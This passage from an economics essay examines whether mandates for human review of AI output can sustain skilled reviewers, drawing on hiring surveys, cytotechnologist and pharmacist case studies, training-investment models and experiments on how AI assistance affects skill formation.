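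These answers are managers' expectations, and they are counted by firm rather than by job, so a few firms that hire a lot could outweigh many that cut a little. Managers whose revenue was falling were more pessimistic, and some of them may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway. None of the questions mentioned a legal duty. Still, the answers are evidence against the idea that firms that value oversight will hire overseers.

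McKinsey Quarterly cites a more encouraging survey, a March 2026 poll of about 1,500 executives and talent managers. Nearly three times as many expected AI to increase entry-level hiring that year as expected a decrease. But a third of the employers in the poll said AI had already reduced the basic tasks from which juniors learn. A firm may therefore keep hiring juniors for jobs that teach them less.

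Research on actual employment is also divided. Rost and Stephany cite an American study that found a relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. They also cite other work in which the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakens once researchers account for working from home.

### Cytotechnologists and the HPV test

Cytotechnologists, who search cervical smears for abnormal cells, have worked under one of the strictest American review laws for more than 30 years. The law limits how many slides they can screen each day and requires them to take a test every year, but it can't guarantee that laboratories will have slides to screen.

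Medical guidelines have greatly reduced the number of smears that cytotechnologists screen. A woman who has a smear every year from the age of 21 to 65 has 45. In 2012 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended a smear every three years, which makes 15. Since 2018 it has also accepted replacing the smear from the age of 30 with a test every five years for HPV, the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancer. A woman on that schedule has three smears in her twenties and eight HPV tests afterwards. If one HPV test in ten is positive and leads to an examination of her cells, cytotechnologists screen about four slides for her in her lifetime.

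American training programmes for cytotechnologists have been closing since the 1990s, and probably fewer than half of them remain. AI can't explain most of this decline. Computers have helped select which areas of a slide to examine since the early 2000s, but the FDA authorised the first digital system that uses modern AI on cervical slides only in 2024. By then, a better test and the change in guidelines had already removed much of the work. AI may well reduce what is left.

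In England, screeners began to leave while laboratories still needed them, because they could see that most of their jobs would soon go. By the end of 2019, the country had switched to testing every sample for HPV and examining the cells only in positive ones, roughly one in eight. The National Audit Office, which reviews public spending, reported that year that laboratories had struggled to keep and recruit screeners because of the planned change. A backlog of close to 100,000 samples had built up in 2018.

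Students choosing a career presumably also want to know how much work there will be in ten years, and they can't learn that from a law about how carefully people must check AI output.

### Paying for a skill that doesn't show

A mandate can raise the pay of good reviewers only if employers and clients can recognise them. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) argues that this is difficult because the ability to oversee an AI system doesn't show in the output and fades when the system is good. Clients and regulators can see that a firm appointed a reviewer and sent her on a course. But if clients can't tell whether she would catch a rare error, they have little reason to pay more for a reviewer who would.

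Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, suggests that a firm could prove its competence by promising to pay clients if its oversight fails, since a firm with poor reviewers couldn't afford to keep the promise. The payment would have to exceed the client's loss, because clients can't prove every failure. If they can prove only half, the firm must promise €200,000 for each €100,000 loss to cover losses on average. But Bauer says American courts limit such payments to compensation, and knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human skill as a reason to allow more.

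### Pharmacists as a test of pay and entry

American pharmacists have had a legal duty to check prescriptions for decades. State rules generally require a pharmacist to verify a prescription before the patient receives it. A 1990 federal law also required states to have pharmacists check prescriptions for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, for problems such as drug interactions and wrong doses. Technicians and machines now fill many bottles, so checking is a large part of a pharmacist's job.

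The United States had too few pharmacists around 2000, and at first the shortage raised pay and expanded training, as optimists about review mandates expect. The number of pharmacy schools grew from about 80 to more than 140 over two decades. But a pharmacist needs at least six years of university, so new graduates kept arriving after the shortage had eased. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, median pay was $116,670 in 2012 and $137,480 in 2024. Consumer prices rose by about 37% over the same period, so real pay fell by about 14%. Applications to pharmacy schools fell too. Other causes contributed to these declines, such as insurers paying pharmacies less, but AI probably had little to do with them.

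The mandate also didn't ensure that pharmacists had enough time for each check. Malone and colleagues (2007) found that the risk of dispensing drugs that interact dangerously rose by about 3% for each extra prescription a pharmacist handled per hour. If the effect compounds, ten extra prescriptions an hour would raise the risk by about a third. In 2023, some pharmacists at CVS and Walgreens walked out over staffing and workload.

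How well pharmacists catch errors seems to depend on the kind of error. Flynn, Barker and Carnahan (2003) observed 50 pharmacies and found 77 mistakes in 4,481 prescriptions, or 1.7%, of which they judged five clinically important. But when the Chicago Tribune sent testers to 255 pharmacies in 2016 with prescriptions for dangerous pairs of drugs, 52% sold the drugs without a warning. Comparing a label with a prescription is routine, whereas spotting an interaction and deciding to interrupt the sale takes pharmaceutical judgement, and a busy pharmacist is tempted to dismiss the software's alert.

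The profession does provide junior practice, since accreditation rules require about 1,740 hours of supervised work before a student graduates. Students pay tuition during those hours and often finish with more than $100,000 of debt, so they bear much of the cost. They may accept this while they expect high pay, and become more reluctant when pay stagnates.

### Reviewers who leave for a rival

The economist Gary Becker explained in 1962 that trainees tend to pay for general training because an employer that pays to teach a skill useful to many firms may lose the worker before it recovers the money.

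Suppose the electrician's bank spends €60,000 training a loan reviewer, who is then worth €30,000 a year more to it than her salary. The bank recovers its money in two years if she stays. A rival that has trained nobody can offer her €20,000 a year more and still gain €10,000 a year. If the bank matches that offer, it needs six years to recover its money. The mandate makes this problem worse in one respect, because it requires the rival to have a competent reviewer too.

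*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models this choice for a firm whose AI usually outperforms its workers. Giving a worker more of the task lowers output now but builds skill that the firm will need if the AI fails. When workers can't leave, the firm invests most in the least skilled, who have the most to learn. When they can leave, the firm also uses training to attract them, and extra skill is most valuable to workers who are already nearly as good as the AI. Investment can therefore shift from the least skilled workers to the most skilled.

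Workers' mobility between firms doesn't always reduce training in this model. If workers care strongly about what a job will teach them, firms may compete by teaching more. One of two identical firms can also end up training people while the other hires from the shared pool. Singh and colleagues assume firms can't outbid each other on pay, which fits a hospital with fixed salary bands better than a law firm.

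Long training adds another risk. A student who starts a six-year course in 2026 must guess what the law will require when she qualifies in 2032. The EU postponed its main oversight duties by 16 months shortly before they were due to start, which is unlikely to have encouraged anyone to build a career on them.

### When AI does the work that paid for training

People without savings have traditionally worked in exchange for training. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) describes juniors who do menial tasks in return for being taught. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano gives the example of a law firm that bills $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer who reviews contracts. If AI reviews the contracts, the junior loses the main work she could offer in exchange for training.

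AI also makes experts more productive, which increases the gain from becoming one. Garicano and Rayo compare the two effects by dividing the output of a fully trained person by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If this ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below e, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI may make it unprofitable. An earlier version of their paper compared the trained person's output, with AI's help, to that of AI alone, a comparison that a firm could make more easily.

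A simplified version of the model shows where e comes from. If the firm keeps everything the junior produces, it has to teach her fast enough for her earning power to grow at the interest rate, *r*, or she will leave. If she starts out producing *a* a year and finishes at *b*, her training lasts *T* = ln(*b*/*a*)/*r* years, and her work has a present value of *a* × *T* to the firm. Teaching her more at the start makes her more productive but shortens the time the firm can keep her. The firm does best when *b*/*a* equals e, which gives a training period of 1/*r*, or ten years at 10% interest.

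Suppose an expert produces $300,000 of work a year. The firm would quickly teach a junior enough to produce about $110,000 a year and then train her for ten years, which is worth $1.1 million to the firm. AI that can replace only people who produce less than $110,000 does no damage, because the firm would have taught her that much at the start anyway. As AI improves past that level, the damage is small at first and then grows quickly. If AI can replace anyone who produces less than $150,000, the junior has to start at that level, her training lasts 6.9 years, and the firm gets $1.04 million. At $250,000, training lasts 1.8 years and the firm gets about $456,000, so it will stop hiring juniors if teaching one costs $500,000 of senior lawyers' time.

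A review mandate could either encourage or discourage the training of future experts. If a firm may not use AI output without a qualified reviewer, qualified people become more valuable, which makes training more worthwhile. But a junior who isn't yet allowed to sign off on reviews may have no useful work to offer in exchange for her training. A mandate could let trainees do part of the review under supervision, which would help if their work is worth more than the supervisor's time.

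The number of training posts also doesn't show who does the teaching. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models how technology changes which experts novices learn from, and how this affects the knowledge of the next generation. Ten posts with the best lawyers in a city may pass on more knowledge than 20 posts elsewhere.

### What people learn from checking

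If firms do keep juniors to check AI output, the checking has to teach them something. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 software developers complete two tasks with a programming library new to them. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the full, correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on the library, without AI.

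The developers with the assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had worked by hand, according to Anthropic, the AI company that supported the study. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, which is the skill a reviewer needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the group without the assistant learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them alone.

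Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Those who had it write the code scored 39%. Those who repeatedly asked it to find and fix their errors scored 24% and took the longest. But developers who let it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it scored 86%, well above the average of those who worked by hand. This suggests that careful review may teach as much as doing the work, but it is only a hint. The 26 people with the assistant chose their own approach, so the most curious may have been the best learners anyway. They also fell into six patterns, so each score comes from a handful of people. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered later.

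*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes other randomised studies with mixed results. In one with 211 participants, access to an AI assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gain was concentrated among those who had asked for explanations, and most of it remained after a week. In a set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. Reviewers in checking-only jobs are also given solutions, without having to ask for them.

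Older education research comes closer to comparing checking with doing. Sweller and Cooper (1985) found that beginners in algebra learned more efficiently by studying worked solutions than by solving equivalent problems. Kalyuga and colleagues (2003) reviewed experiments in which this advantage shrank or reversed as learners gained knowledge. Lundstrom and Baker (2009) found that students of English who only reviewed other students' essays improved their own writing more than students who only received reviews.

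Together, these experiments suggest that checking can help beginners learn but is a poor way to complete their training. Algebra students also know that the worked solutions are correct, whereas a junior who reviews AI output has to find the errors. If nobody tells her what she missed, she may learn the AI's mistakes as if they were correct. IMD, a Swiss business school, notes that managers used to coach juniors by editing their drafts, which is harder when AI writes the first draft. The manager then corrects the AI's mistakes and can't see the junior's own reasoning in the draft.

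Reviewers' expertise matters most in unusual cases. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that AI is far less helpful when a doctor or lawyer faces something unfamiliar, and that whether it helps at all then depends on what the user already knows how to do.

### Why a better checker can leave weaker staff

An employer could train its reviewers well, keep them all, and still let their skills decline. In Gan and Gan's model, described earlier, the organisation with the best automated checker detects the fewest errors when its checker fails, at first only 21.5%, compared with 75.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. This happens even though the first organisation's managers anticipate the decline and care about every error.

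The model adds together human skill and the automated checker as separate sources of evidence. In the illustration, extra evidence helps less when the organisation already has plenty. If staff have no special training and the checker is weak, Gan and Gan's formula gives a detection rate of 47%, and one unit of human skill raises it to 59%. With the best checker, the same unit raises detection from 99.15% to 99.39%, which may not be worth the cost. If the checker fails, that unit would raise detection from 13% to 30%, but managers expect failures to be uncommon and give them less weight.

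The organisation with the weakest checker therefore keeps all its routine work as practice for staff, one with a middling checker keeps 31%, and one with the best checker keeps none. An organisation that bears only part of the harm from its errors keeps less skill. With the middling checker, an organisation that bears all the harm detects 50% of errors when the checker first fails, and one that bears 30% of the harm detects 23%. A bank that wrongly refuses the electrician also bears only part of the harm, because he suffers most of the loss.

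The result depends on the assumption that evidence from people and evidence from machines can replace each other. If skilled reviewers benefit more from a good checker than unskilled ones do, a better checker could make skill more valuable. The weakness is also temporary, because the organisation starts rebuilding as soon as the checker fails. After ten periods, the organisation that had the best checker detects 71.5% of errors, only about six percentage points less than the organisation that had the weakest.

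But retraining comes too late for the first decisions. In the earlier example, the organisation makes four decisions before new training helps, and it loses 10% of its skill between each decision and the next. It therefore needs 37% extra skill at the start, since 1/0.9³ is about 1.37. If training took one period longer, there would be four losses, and the organisation would have to start with 1/0.9⁴, or about 1.52, times the required skill.

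A law could counter this by setting a minimum detection rate for staff working without the checker. In the model, a 50% minimum adds nothing to the organisation's costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15% with the best one. That seems a modest cost for a fallback that works, though the real cost in lending or medicine is unknown. The AI Act has no such minimum, so an employer can comply while its reviewers' skills decline.

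### Who pays for the remedies

The possible remedies differ in who pays for them and in what they secure.

| Remedy | Who pays | What it secures |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly funded training posts | Taxpayers | Places for beginners |
| Training levy | All employers in an industry | Money even from firms that poach |
| Scheduled work without AI | Each employer | Regular practice |
| Simulation | Employers or professional bodies | Practice on rare cases |
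| Tests of unaided performance | Employers or reviewers | Evidence of skill |
| Shared pool of reviewers | The organisations that use it | Access to scarce experts |
| Automated checks | Each employer | A need for fewer reviewers |

Public funding addresses poaching most directly, because taxpayers benefit whichever employer the trainee ends up with. The American health programme Medicare has long helped hospitals pay for junior doctors' training, but in 1997 Congress capped the number of posts it supports, so the supply depends on a budget decision as well as on need. Silicon Continent cites Singapore, which refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training. Such subsidies also pay for some training that firms would have provided anyway.

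Trainees could instead repay the firm by working for lower pay after they qualify, an option Kim (2026) mentions in *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?*, an account of Garicano and Rayo's research. This moves the cost to people at the start of their careers. It would also tie reviewers to the employer whose system they are supposed to challenge, which seems a particularly bad idea for this job.

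A levy makes firms that poach trained reviewers contribute to the cost of training. If 100 lenders each pay €6,000 a year into a fund, it can train ten reviewers a year at €60,000 each, and a lender that hires one of them from a rival has already paid its share. But levy money doesn't necessarily go to future experts. The British apprenticeship levy has taken 0.5% of large employers' pay bills since 2017. In January 2026 the government stopped funding new master's-level apprenticeships in England for most people over 21, including the one that qualifies people as solicitors. It reasonably wanted to spend more on younger people and lower-level courses instead.

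Employers can provide practice by reserving some work for people. Singh and colleagues mention requiring staff to complete a minimum number of cases without AI before they get access to it, or having them commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. The oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI. The University of Bath's *AI could mark the end of young people learning on the job* goes further and urges employers to keep giving juniors work that AI can do faster.

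If a loan officer spends one hour of a seven-hour day assessing two applications by hand, she completes 440 a year. The bank then needs about 17% more officers to review the same number of files, but it can use the decisions made by hand to check its model. A firm has a reason to stop assessing applications by hand if its competitors don't do it, so a legal minimum would probably work better than a voluntary one.

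Simulation takes less working time, but it needs cases with known answers, such as old mammograms. A bank doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans, and court records show how a judge ruled but not which arguments a better lawyer would have found.

Tests don't build skill, but they could help with Bauer's problem by making skill visible, so that good reviewers can earn more. A record of completed work can't show a person's own skill if they had AI available. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) therefore compares years of practice records with results in evaluations that prohibit AI. Gan and Gan estimate that a test with 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones can distinguish a reviewer whose skill is far too low from one who meets a demanding standard, but can't detect a small decline from one period to the next. At six minutes per case, each reviewer would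 need 20 hours. Testing everyone every two or three years seems affordable for a bank, and a small clinic could use a test run by a professional body.

Shared pools suit translators and speakers of small languages, whose work comes in irregularly. They are less reliable as a fallback for AI, because many organisations may use the same model. If that model fails, they will all call the pool at once. Pools also tend to hire people who are already experts, unless their members agree to fund trainees too.

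Automated checks are the cheapest way to cope with a shortage of reviewers, and they suit tasks such as looking up whether a cited case exists. But in Gan and Gan's model, each improvement in the checks weakens the reason to keep people in practice. An organisation can partly compensate by being more cautious when a checker fails. In the model, staff detect 21.5% of errors at the start of a failure if they tolerate false alarms on 5% of sound cases, and 50.6% if they tolerate them on 20%. A bank could do this by holding back doubtful loans for a few days, but an emergency department can't make its patients wait.

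Gan and Gan suggest combining three requirements, as the rules for nuclear reactors do: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and supervised practice for anyone who falls short. This would keep existing reviewers competent but wouldn't bring in new ones. A mandate could also require organisations to fund trainees in proportion to the number of reviewers they use. If reviewers work for 30 years and take three years to train, an industry with 100 of them needs ten people in training at any time. If they leave after 15 years, it needs 20.
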